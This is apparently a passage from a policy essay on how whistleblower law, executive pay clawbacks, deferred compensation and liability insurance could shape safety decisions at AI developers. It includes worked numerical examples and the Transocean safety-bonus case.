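California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to their managers, the state's Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and pass the reports to directors and officers at least once a quarter. A director who ignored several warnings would be easier to sue under *Caremark*. SB 53 does not protect employees who report to the insurer, although the insurer might be able to act sooner than a court.

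### Could the law make safety decisions more personal?

A government could make executives pay part of the damages themselves and forbid companies to reimburse or insure them. Under American stock exchange rules, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must already recover bonuses that executives earned on the incorrect figures, and it may not reimburse them. A similar rule could require AI companies to recover bonuses from executives who hid a serious safety problem.

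Too much personal liability would make executives overcautious. Suppose a well-tested release would leave the company $30 million better off even after paying for expected harm, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. An executive with 1 percent of the shares would gain $300,000 from the release. If she personally owed $50 million after an accident, her expected loss would be $500,000, so she would block the release. She might also move to a job with less responsibility, leaving the decision to someone with fewer assets to lose.

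Deferred pay is a milder option. The developer could hold back $10 million of an executive's pay for five years and cancel it if a model released on her watch did serious harm. The evaluation programme lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, so it would raise the expected value of her deferred pay by $100,000. Added to the $40,000 gain on her shares, that would outweigh the $50,000 cost of a delayed launch. She could lose the money even after changing jobs, so leaving before an accident would not protect her. Fixed sums would work better than shares, because shares would also reward her for taking risks that paid off.

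When a company ties pay to safety, how it measures safety matters as much as how much it pays. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year an explosion on the rig killed 11 people. The company had scored well on its bonus formula, which measured its overall record of incidents that year. The executives gave the bonuses away after a public outcry. An AI developer that paid bonuses for a low number of reported incidents could also reward managers in a year with a serious accident, and would give them a reason to report fewer incidents.

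The prospect of losing pay after an accident similarly tempts executives to hide evidence. A board could reduce this temptation by cancelling more pay for concealing a problem than for having one, and by cancelling none when someone reports a near miss promptly. Whistleblower protection makes the penalty for concealment more credible, because anyone else who saw a failed test could report a manager who hid it. Such protection is probably a safer first step than heavy personal liability, because it helps directors, courts and insurers learn what happened without making executives personally answerable for every unlucky release.

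### Reputation and mission

Many people who work on AI safety would be careful even if nobody could sue them. They may fear causing a disaster, want the respect of colleagues or have joined a company for its stated mission. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Liability does not explain this refusal, which lost the company business.

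If reputation and mission drive most safety decisions, insurance should reduce safety effort less than the simple model predicts. A researcher who never thinks about her employer's legal bills won't become careless when an insurer starts paying them. But she won't respond to a premium discount either, so an insurer could have excellent information about a developer's care and still have little influence over it.

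A company's mission can also encourage haste, because a founder who believes that the most careful company should lead the field may see delay as dangerous. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. Coxon and Robinson worked at companies that describe safety as part of their purpose, and both left because they thought those companies were falling short.

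Trout argues that a yearly premium makes future damages harder for managers to ignore, but this depends on who in the company pays the premium. If the finance department pays a $20 million premium from a central account, the manager planning a launch may never hear about it. If the launch team pays from its own budget and can keep a $7 million discount for running the $6 million evaluation programme, the manager has a reason to run the programme, because doing so leaves the team with $1 million more to spend.
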